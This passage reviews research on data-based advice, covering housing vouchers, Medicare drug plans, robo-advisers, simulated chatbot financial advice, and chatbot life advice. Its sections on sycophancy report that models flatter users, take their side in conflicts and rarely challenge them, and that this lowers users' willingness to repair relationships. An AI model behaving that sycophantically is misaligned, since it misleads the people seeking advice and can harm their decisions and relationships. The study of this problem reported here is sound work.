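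Many families had apparently been living in low-rated areas because of obstacles to moving, rather than because they preferred those areas. Three years after the first move, 58.6% of the families who had received help lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4% of the others. In a survey of some of the families after they moved, 64.2% of those offered help were "very satisfied" with their new neighbourhood, compared with 45.5% of the others. A better forecast would have done little to help a family whose main obstacle was a landlord who wouldn't accept a voucher.

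The benefit to the children is still a prediction. Bergman and colleagues estimate that a child who moves at birth and stays throughout childhood will have about $212,000 (8.3%) more household income over a lifetime. The estimate assumes that the neighbourhoods will affect today's children as they affected earlier ones, and that the neighbourhoods won't change as more families with vouchers arrive.

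A larger trial of similar help is under way at eight American sites. *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report* (Lubell, Gubits and colleagues, 2025) is an early account of it for the federal housing department. Its preliminary findings on where families moved cover the first 596 to enrol, according to Allegheny County, one of the sites. The Metropolitan Council, the regional government for Minneapolis and St Paul, reports that the department later moved the end of enrolment and data collection from April 2028 to June 2026. The trial will therefore probably include fewer families than planned.

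## Does data-based advice improve large purchases and financial choices?

The Seattle families had to weigh rent against schools, safety and distance from relatives. Many financial choices are simpler, because the options differ mainly in what they cost. Someone choosing prescription drug insurance can list every plan sold in her area and look up the prices before buying.

Health plan choices are also easier to study than jobs or marriages, where nobody knows how happy a person would have been with the option they turned down. Researchers can calculate what a patient would have paid under every plan she rejected, assuming only that she would have taken the same drugs.

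### Ranking two insurance plans

Suppose Ruth, who is 70, takes a blood-pressure pill and uses an inhaler. There is a 20% chance that her doctor will add an expensive new drug next year. She can choose between two plans.

| Cost to Ruth over the year | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $240 | $600 |
| Her share of the price of her current drugs | $600 | $360 |
| Her share of the price of the new drug | $1,800 | $600 |
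| Total if she doesn't need the new drug | $840 | $960 |
| Total if she does | $2,640 | $1,560 |

The expected cost of each plan is the average of its two totals, weighted by how likely they are. For Plan A it is 0.8 × $840 + 0.2 × $2,640 = $1,200, and for Plan B it is $1,080. Plan B is $120 cheaper on average and protects her better in a bad year.

Ruth could easily choose Plan A, because its premium is $360 lower and it costs less as long as her health stays the same. But Plan A has the lower expected cost only if her chance of needing the new drug is below 10%. She can't estimate that chance well from her own experience, but records of what similar patients needed the following year can provide an estimate.

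### Money left on the table

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65, has offered drug coverage through competing private insurers since 2006. In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2011) used pharmacy records to study 477,393 people who bought a separate drug plan in the first year. Most had more than 40 plans to choose from. The researchers calculated what each person would have paid for their prescriptions and premium under every plan available locally.

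Only 12.2% of people had chosen the cheapest drug plan. On average, people could have cut their total spending on premiums and drugs by 30.9%. This calculation relies on hindsight about which drugs people would need, but the choices looked even worse when Abaluck and Gruber used the previous year's prescriptions instead.

Some people might be willing to pay more on average to avoid a very expensive year. To allow for this, Abaluck and Gruber compared each person with 200 others who had used similar amounts of medicine the year before, and calculated how much costs varied within that group under each plan. The typical person could still have saved 23.3% without taking on more risk. People seemed to make the mistake Ruth is tempted to make, giving premiums much more weight than their expected pharmacy bills.

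A cheap plan may also have poor customer service, or require paperwork before it pays for a drug. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015), in *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?*, re-examined the question using official Medicare records from 2006 to 2010. When they allowed for the possibility that buyers cared about any difference between insurers, 79% of choices were consistent with some sensible set of preferences. The median extra value that a buyer would have to place on her chosen insurer to justify her choice was only $47 a year.

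They also overturned one of Abaluck and Gruber's more striking results. At the time, standard plans paid nothing across a wide middle range of drug spending, known as the "donut hole". In the original data, about 10% of people bought extra cover for this gap whether they spent little or a lot on drugs, as if they had ignored their own needs. But those data came from pharmacy records that missed some prescriptions. In the fuller official records, people's choices did depend on whether the extra cover would benefit them.

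But the 79% comes from a very lenient test, which in effect counts a choice as a mistake only if the same insurer sold a plan that was cheaper and no riskier. A buyer who picked a familiar name without looking at anything else would usually pass. Abaluck and Gruber (2016) defended their original model in a reply, *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, and called such tests "inherently conservative with respect to detecting mistakes".

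Both sides' results suggest that advice could help. About a fifth of choices failed even the lenient test, and people whose choices passed may not have known how much extra they were paying for an insurer they preferred. If Ruth learns that Plan A will cost her $120 more on average, she can decide for herself whether its better phone service is worth that much.

*Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016) found that people learned little from choosing a drug plan every year, and that the savings they missed grew over time, mainly because the plans on offer changed. Only about 10% of people switch plans in a typical year, according to *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* (Hodson and Bruine de Bruin, 2025).

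### Who uses the calculation?

In late 2016, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale tested whether showing people a ranking would change their choices (*How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, 2019). They invited 29,451 patients of a large Californian medical group to join the trial and offered them a $50 gift certificate. 1,185 (4%) enrolled.

The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of its website. The control group saw links to public sources of help and a reminder that they could change plans. A second group saw every available plan with a personal cost estimate, based on the drugs in their medical records. A third group saw the same list with a score out of 100 for each plan and the top three labeled as recommended. The score combined the cost estimate with Medicare's quality rating, so it added no new facts about the plans.

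In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. The cost estimates alone raised this by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while adding the scores and labels raised it by 8 points. People who saw the estimates, scores and labels also chose plans that cut their expected costs by an average of $94 more than the control group's choices did. They were more likely to be very satisfied with how they had chosen, although more of them spent over an hour choosing.

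These savings are estimates based on the participants' drugs at the start of the trial, not on their later bills. The tool also left out drugs that people might need later unless they entered them, so it would have recommended Plan A to Ruth if the two plans had equal quality ratings. The recommendations didn't clearly make people more likely to pick one of the top three plans, so some of the benefit may have come from prompting people to leave a bad plan, whichever one they moved to.

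The people who enrolled were healthier than those who didn't, and 96% of them had used the medical group's online records, compared with 69% of everyone invited. Bundorf and her colleagues used a causal forest to predict who would respond most to the tool, and found that those people were the least likely to sign up. A website that people have to seek out will therefore tend to miss those whose choices it would change most.

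Offering help in person doesn't fully solve this. Hodson and Bruine de Bruin describe a programme in which pharmacy students gave 1,300 free consultations between 2008 and 2010. Of the people who came, 39% were overpaying and accepted help to switch, but 33% were overpaying and declined it. Letters can reach people who wouldn't book a consultation. In one trial, 28% of people who received a letter listing their possible savings switched plans, compared with 17% of those who didn't.

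### Giving the tool to an agent

Another approach is to give the calculation to someone the customer is already talking to. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2021) studied a company whose agents help retired people choose private Medicare plans by phone. These plans cover hospital and doctors' bills as well as drugs, which makes the costs harder to predict.

In 2015 few agents used software to compare costs. By 2017 the company had trained its agents to use a tool made by the firm Picwell and required them to run it for every customer. The tool searches a database of 1.2 million patients for people of similar age and sex to the customer who take similar drugs. It then applies each plan's rules to those people's medical bills for the following year. Unlike the tool in the Californian trial, it would have allowed for the chance that Ruth would need a new drug.

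Without the tool, the agents did little to help customers with costs. In 2015 their customers' plans cost an average of $1,260 more than the best available option, and agents and customers together gave premiums six or seven times as much weight as other expected costs. In 2017 they gave the two almost equal weight. Gruber and colleagues estimate that choices in 2017 would have been $278 worse, on average, if agents and customers had weighed the plans as they did in 2015.

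The agents who had been worst at finding cheap plans improved a lot, while the best hardly changed. Calls also became about 20% shorter. The tool didn't score how many doctors a plan covered, and agents gave this as much weight as before. This division of labour seems sensible, and it fits Dawes's view that people are better at noticing what matters than at adding it up.

The company introduced the tool everywhere at once, so the study compares two years and is not a randomised trial. Gruber and colleagues found no similar improvement among other buyers in the same markets, so a general trend is a less likely explanation. But they measured savings with the tool's own cost estimates, and all four own part of Picwell.

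Customers' later choices provide better evidence. The company assigned customers to agents at random, and some agents tended to choose plans that the tool scored higher. Customers of an agent whose choices scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points less likely to change plans a year later. This suggests that high-scoring plans suited people, although those agents may also have been better in other ways.

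Advice like this could also change the prices it is based on. If a tool steers sicker people into generous plans and healthier people out of them, those plans will cost more to run and insurers may raise their premiums. Gruber and colleagues found that better choices did increase this sorting by health.

### Automated investment advice

The future price of a share is much harder to predict than a pharmacy bill. But an investor can reduce her risk without predicting which shares will rise. Suppose every share has the same expected return, a yearly volatility (standard deviation) of 30%, and a correlation of 0.25 with every other share. If she divides her money equally among n shares, her volatility is

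30% × √(0.25 + 0.75/n).

That figure is 23.7% with two shares, 17.1% with ten and 15.7% with 30, while her expected return stays the same. Going from two shares to 30 therefore helps an investor a lot, but going from ten to 30 helps little.

Robo-advisers are automated services that recommend or manage investments. A 2019 study by Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi found that investors who had held few shares had less volatile portfolios and better returns after adopting a robo-adviser, while those who were already diversified gained much less and traded more. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Rossi and Stephen Utkus also found larger gains among less diversified investors.

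### Following an AI's advice for a lifetime

General-purpose chatbots have spread much faster than robo-advisers, and about half of American adults have asked one about money. Nobody has yet followed a chatbot's advice from youth to old age, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues simulated the effects of doing so in *AI Financial Advice* (2026).

Researchers asked 1,000 Americans to write a chatbot prompt describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who started at age 22 with no savings. Each year, the simulation gave every virtual person a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the numbers changed to match the virtual person's own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the prompt, and a smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's pay changes, job losses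 and market returns at random.

One virtual 26-year-old, for example, had $62,223 available after tax and $24,380 in savings. The advice was to keep three to six months of expenses in an emergency fund and invest perhaps 15–25% of gross pay. Following this advice, the smaller model split the $62,223 into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for a diversified stock fund.

The virtual people did what economists usually recommend. Almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas over 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. Nearly all the virtual people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, while a third of the real respondents owned none. The share of the virtual people's wealth in stocks fell after about age 45. A newer OpenAI model and a Google model produced similar results.

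The advice was worse on when to use savings. When a virtual person lost a job, income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even if the person had plenty of savings. In the economists' own model, spending barely falls, because covering such a loss is one of the main reasons to save. The advice was just as cautious in retirement, when more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less. It also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means selling some shares after their price rises to bring risk back to the intended level.

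A more detailed prompt, written by the researchers, made spending steadier after a job loss but didn't fix the lack of rebalancing. Prompts written by women led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than those written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into shares. In a separate test, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex. This label accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified shares, and differences in what men and women had written accounted for the rest.

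A simulation like this measures how closely advice matches an economic model, not how real lives turn out. The model's ideal person cares only about how much she spends over her lifetime and how much that spending varies, which leaves out concerns such as supporting a sick parent or wanting to retire early. Higher wealth at 60 doesn't prove the advice was better, since people can reach it by spending less when young or by taking more risk. The comparison with real savers also assumes that the virtual people follow every recommendation for decades.

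### Do people follow it?

People follow data-based advice only partly. Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 investment products. The employees then saw an AI recommendation and could change their choices. They received a small bonus based on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

Each employee saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio recommendation, assigned at random. Two versions of GPT-4 had produced the recommendations from the same information. The aggressive portfolio had an expected yearly return about 3 percentage points higher, but its volatility was also about 6 points higher.

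After seeing the advice, 81% of employees changed their portfolios. Almost all of them moved towards the recommendation, but only about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in employees' final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no clear effect.

Some people had a mistaken reason for holding back. When asked afterwards, 27% thought their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but the researchers calculated that this was true for only 3%.

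The recommendation people saw mainly changed how much risk they took and had no detectable effect on their return per unit of risk. An employee could therefore end up with a riskier pension because she happened to use one version of a chatbot rather than another. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so the results can't show whether advice was better than none. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may give better recommendations, but people may still move only halfway toward them.

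### Houses and cars

A buyer can calculate the cost of a large purchase such as a car, but the experience of owning it is much harder to forecast. Suppose one car costs $24,000 and will sell for $12,000 after five years, with fuel, insurance and repairs at $3,300 a year. Another costs $21,000 and will sell for $8,000, with running costs of $4,100 a year. Over five years, the first costs $28,500 and the second $33,500. The second car is $3,000 cheaper to buy but costs $1,000 a year more to own, just as the plan with the lower premium cost Ruth more overall.

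Past sales make the resale value of a common car model reasonably predictable. They can also show a house buyer whether a seller is asking far more than similar homes nearby have fetched. But sales records don't include how much the owners enjoyed living in their homes. A buyer can use a calculator to estimate that a second bathroom adds $20,000 to the price of a house, and she still has to guess how often she will be glad of it. The most useful figure may be the full yearly cost of each option, because it shows how much she would pay for the one she likes better.

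### Who pays for the recommendation?

This assumes that the adviser is trying to find the best option for the buyer. Suppose the insurer behind Plan A pays a comparison website $200 for every customer, and the insurer behind Plan B pays nothing. The website can put Plan A first without publishing any false numbers, by ranking plans on the premium plus the cost of Ruth's current drugs and leaving out the new drug she may need. Ruth would see that Plan A is $120 cheaper and have no way of knowing that a fairer calculation would reverse the order.

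Gruber and colleagues cite several studies in which financial advisers put their own fees ahead of their clients' results, and note that insurers often pay brokers different commissions. The agents in their study earned the same bonus whichever plan a customer chose within a given type of cover, so the tool's success there may not carry over to brokers who earn more from some insurers than others. Even those agents earned more than twice as much for selling medical and drug cover together as for selling drug cover alone.

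Chatbots already recommend particular brands. In the life-cycle simulation, 7% of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned products from the investment company Vanguard, although fewer than 3% of respondents had named any specific fund or share. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, considers such suggestions reasonable but warns that AI companies "may" have "an incentive to get people to buy certain products" (Blumberg, 2026, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*). His warning concerns the future and is not evidence that any company has tilted its advice. Researchers could test for tilted advice by sending a chatbot the same prompts before and after its maker signs a deal with a seller, and comparing how often it recommends that seller's products.

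## Do AI chatbots give life advice that leaves people better off?

People also ask chatbots whether to take a job, leave a partner or move to another city. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people were asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

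The share on ChatGPT may be higher. On 29 November 2026, The New York Times reported that an internal OpenAI document put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, with nearly half of those about relationships and other interpersonal problems. An OpenAI employee gave the document to the newspaper, and the company has not published the figure (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). That would put interpersonal problems at about 7% of ChatGPT conversations, compared with 0.7% for relationships on Claude. The gap is tenfold, so the companies probably define these requests differently.

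### What a chatbot's advice rests on

A rule for nurses starts from records of what happened to earlier nurses, but a chatbot starts from a model trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. That writing contains a lot of knowledge about leaving jobs, but it doesn't record how often each piece of advice worked. Nurses who left and flourished may be more likely to post about it than those who left and felt much the same.

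Developers then adjust the model, partly using people's opinions of its answers. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one they preferred. Suppose a nurse writes that she wants to resign. One answer praises her courage, and the other asks whether she has tried to get a transfer. If most raters prefer the praise, the model becomes more likely to give praise. The method doesn't measure how satisfied she is two years later.

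The chatbot also gets only the user's side of the story. If a woman describes a quarrel with her boyfriend, his version is missing, but a friend who knows them both could fill in some of it.

Chatbot advice may still be good. A chatbot can suggest options a person has overlooked, and it can apply a statistical rule if given one. But before anyone relies on a rule, developers can test its forecasts on data that weren't used to build it, whereas a chatbot that encourages a nurse to leave a job usually makes no forecast precise enough to test.

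Faisal reports that OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that it could inflame a user's emotions, analyse a situation without enough context, and give definite answers to questions that can't be answered with certainty, such as "Will he love me again?"

### What people like

People who read a chatbot's advice tend to think well of it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice judged the replies without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked both models' answers above the top-voted comments, by a wider margin when considering long-term benefit.

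But nobody in the study followed the advice, so the ratings of "long-term benefit" were the raters' intuitive predictions about strangers' lives. The raters also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. GPT-5 was slightly less sycophantic.

People showed a similar preference in live conversations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before making a final decision, some discussed it with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest did not discuss it. People rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard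 deviations on each measure.

The human advisers were a fairly weak comparison. They were strangers who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the model, and gave reasons for their recommendations much less often. A good friend or a career counsellor might have scored better.

### When the model agrees too much

Users' approval of advice is a poor guide to its quality if they approve of being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on more than 11,000 questions and statements. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models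 sided with them in 51% of cases.

But Reddit users may be unusually harsh, as Maier and colleagues point out. Their own experiment offers a fairer comparison because the human advisers were ordinary participants with instructions similar to the model's. Using prompts from Cheng's team, they found that GPT-5.5 explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The model never openly challenged the user, and the humans did so in only 3% of conversations. Agreeing with someone about how much to give to charity does less harm than agreeing with them in a quarrel, since there is no correct amount to give.

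Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to measure the effects of too much agreement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to a sycophantic version or one that disagreed more readily. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read replies about imaginary conflicts. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not protect them from these effects.

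Everyone in these experiments received advice, so the results can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot. The researchers also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. In the real conflicts, they couldn't know who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

Even so, the experiments show why advice can't be judged by its popularity. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the model's answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Training models on users' ratings can reward answers that leave the other person out.

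Anthropic used an automatic grader to check Claude's ordinary conversations for signs of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise or giving way when a user objected. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations seeking guidance, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). These rates are lower than the 51% above but aren't comparable with it, since that figure comes from posts selected because the writer was in the wrong. The grader was also another version of Claude, so it may have missed some of the same things.

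Claude was sycophantic more often when giving relationship advice, seemingly in part because users pushed back more. They did so in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not.

Anthropic then created artificial relationship problems that included this kind of pressure and used them to train its next models. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. To test the result, Anthropic gave the new models the beginnings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused this, because many other things changed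 between the two models. The test suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without waiting for users to ask, but it doesn't show that anyone's relationship improved.

### What people follow

People may like advice but not follow it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice. The 2,302 participants, who were representative of the British population, each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

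Chance placed people in one of nine conditions. Eight of them involved a conversation about the chosen topic, and they covered every combination of three features:

- whether the model's instructions stressed safe practice, drawing on methods from psychotherapy
- whether they asked for advice that people could act on or for general advice
- whether the model could see the person's background and survey answers

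In the ninth condition, the control, people talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered further questions. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Giving the model personal information was the only thing that clearly changed this share, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were nearly as willing to follow advice when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed it.

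These figures probably overstate how much GPT-4o changed people's lives. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, although they had only chatted about their interests. Some people may have said yes to please the researchers, and others may have followed advice to do something they were planning anyway. The researchers didn't check what anyone had done.

In Maier and colleagues' study, advice made no clear difference to decisions about money. Out of £97, people gave an average of £25.80 to charity after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to about £10 compared with no advice. The model seems to have adapted to its users. When the researchers asked it directly how much to give, it gave the whole £97 in all 20 attempts.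 In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

Bigger choices are not necessarily harder to influence. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided about an important choice. Most were choosing between courses, careers or places to live. Each named two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer, and said which they leaned toward.

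For most participants, the researchers then built one or more "future selves". Software aged a photograph of the person by 30 years and cloned their voice, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated memories of a life in which they had taken a particular option. Participants talked to these future selves for 7 to 10 minutes. Some met the future self for one option, while others met both. Another group also met a future self who had taken a third option, which the program generated from the person's stated goals. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering who liked teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

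| What participants met | Change in preference | Share who made it | Share in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future self for option A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Future self for option B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Future selves for A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Future selves for A, B and a new option | Moved to the new option, or another of their own | 20.0% | 2.7% |

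Each group had only about 38 people, so the 20.0% in the last row is eight people and the 2.7% is one. The results for a single future self were not significant at the usual 5% level. The other two were significant, although the published p-values of 0.015 and 0.019 match one-sided tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.03 for both.

The researchers asked about people's preferences immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how many acted on the change or were glad they had. The design also favoured whichever option had a future self, because the program described a good outcome for every path. Someone who met only a contented doctor never heard how engineering might have worked out well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the characters simulations, "not prophecies", and intend them to prompt reflection. But if a ten-minute conversation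 with an invented character can move someone toward a career that a program generated, a change of mind is not evidence that the advice was good.

### Whether it helps

Luettgau and colleagues measured how people felt after the conversation by combining ten questionnaires, on matters such as mood, anxiety and life satisfaction, into a single well-being score. Immediately afterward, people who had discussed a personal problem scored roughly 0.09 standard deviations lower than those who had discussed hobbies. This gap may be due as much to the hobby conversations as to the advice, since talking about hobbies briefly made people feel better.

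After two to three weeks, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so the trial found no lasting difference. People whose model had their personal information did slightly better (by 0.05) than those whose model didn't, but no better than people who had talked about hobbies. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, including in the hobby group. This suggests that people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

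The trial also found little sign of harm. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition got noticeably worse on a short test for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between conditions. A filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one.

The control group also talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, but about hobbies instead of a problem, so the trial did not compare advice with deciding unaided. The difference would have been zero if both kinds of conversation had helped equally or if neither had helped, so this result doesn't show that AI advice is useless. However, average well-being returned roughly to where it had started, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely.

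Three weeks is also too soon to judge a major decision. A nurse who resigned after the conversation might still be working out her notice. In Levitt's coin-toss study, the estimated benefit of making an important change was unclear after two months and large after six. Many of the people who talked to the chatbot presumably weren't facing a major decision, and a conversation about sleeping better can't have a large effect on where someone lives or works.

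The version of GPT-4o in the trial dates from May 2024, and people now use much more capable models. These may give better advice, but they may also be more persuasive, in which case more people would follow their advice, good or bad. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

Repeated use might have effects that one conversation doesn't. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long survey they had filled in, and the third's had no personal information. All three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and to feel closer to it. Personal information made no clear difference to these changes.

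Personalisation did affect how people received the advice. After the first day, both personalised groups reported being less likely to take the advice than the group without personalisation. In one of these groups, the chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so the instructions to be personal may have put people off. People in every group then became more willing to take the advice.

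By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. They had become less comfortable asking people, except in the group whose chatbot used the survey. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much of this was due to the chatbot. It also didn't measure whether participants' relationships improved.

Better evidence on this point comes from studies of sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were almost as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people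 could choose between response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

If this result holds up, a chatbot could leave someone worse off even when each piece of advice is harmless, because she may stop asking her friends, who know things about her that she would never think to tell the chatbot.

### A trial that would settle it

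None of these studies tests whether people facing a major decision do better with a chatbot than without one. A trial could recruit people seriously considering a change such as leaving a job or moving to another city. They would first record their options, which way they are leaning and how they expect to feel. Researchers would then randomly assign them to discuss the decision with a chatbot, discuss it with a trained human adviser, or decide as they normally would.

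Adding a group whose chatbot is instructed to challenge them and ask for the other side of the story would be useful. For decisions with good records, another group could receive forecasts from a statistical rule. The trial would then show whether either the chatbot or the rule adds anything to the other.

It seems reasonable for researchers to use people's satisfaction with the relevant part of their lives after a year as the main outcome, with regret, income and a friend's ratings as further measures. For decisions about relationships, they should also ask the partner, because advice that makes one person happier by making the other miserable shouldn't count as a success.

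Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. But researchers can't stop the control group from using chatbots at home. If 70% of those offered the chatbot used it for their decision, and 30% of the control group used one anyway, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.04 standard deviations, and each group would need about 10,000 people.

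AI companies could study the outcomes of chatbot advice on a scale far beyond most university studies. Anthropic found about 38,000 people seeking guidance in a single sample of its conversations, and it has proposed interviewing users afterward to learn what happened. Interviews alone would not rule out selection effects. To address this, a company could randomly assign consenting users to two versions of a model, one more inclined to disagree than the other, and ask them a year later how their decisions had turned out. This would show which version gives better advice, but not whether either is better than no advice.

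Both versions would probably be out of date by the time the results arrived. The company could keep them available to check whether newer models give similar advice in the same situations. The old results would still be informative where the advice was similar, and the company would know to retest the kinds of decision where it wasn't.

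## When should a person overrule the recommendation?

Paul Meehl, who made the case for formulas, accepted that people should sometimes overrule them. In his example, as Recht retells it, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A table of his past behaviour gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg should put the chance near zero.

A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account. Suppose a program recommends that the nurse move to the clinic, and she then learns that the clinic will close in the spring. That fact meets all three conditions. Her hospital manager's retirement is missing from the form too, but it probably isn't decisive. Her months of bad sleep may matter a great deal, but if they have already lowered the satisfaction score she entered, she would be counting them twice.

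Unlike the other two conditions, rarity is not strictly necessary, because a decisive fact missing from the program would justify overruling it even if the fact were common. But a common fact of this kind would make the program badly wrong again and again, giving its developers plenty of cases to learn from. A nurse who thinks she has found a common one should therefore suspect that it is less decisive than it seems.

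### Too many broken legs

Suppose the program picks the better of two options for 70 out of 100 nurses, and mistakes are equally bad in either direction. If 100 randomly chosen nurses did the opposite of its recommendation, only 30 would end up with the better option. Overruling the program helps only in cases where it is wrong more than half the time. A nurse who learns something that raises the chance of error from 30% to 45% has good reason to doubt the recommendation, but should still follow it.

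Rare facts are also easy to find. If the form leaves out 50 unrelated facts, each true of only one person in 20, there is a 92% chance that at least one is true of the nurse. If she dislikes the recommendation, she has a reason to look for one. She can guard against using it as an excuse by writing down, before she sees the recommendation, which facts would lead her to overrule it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether bail judges in a large American city made better decisions when they overruled an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm estimated whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About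 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar defendants, so the difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. A nurse deciding whether to move might make the same mistake if a friend's move had gone badly the week before.

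These estimates are indirect, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) supports the same conclusion. It found that, at 15 firms that had introduced a job test, managers who more often appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse workers.

Both studies concern decisions about strangers. Angelova and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to a personal choice, in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did. They suggest that greater knowledge may explain this. If so, some people overrule general advice for good reasons, but few know as much about changing jobs as a doctor knows about medicines.

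### Which group does she belong to?

People who reject a forecast often feel that the program has compared them with the wrong people. The group of past cases used for comparison is called a *reference class*, and everyone belongs to many of them. The invented figures below show how often nurses who left their hospitals were glad two years later that they had left.

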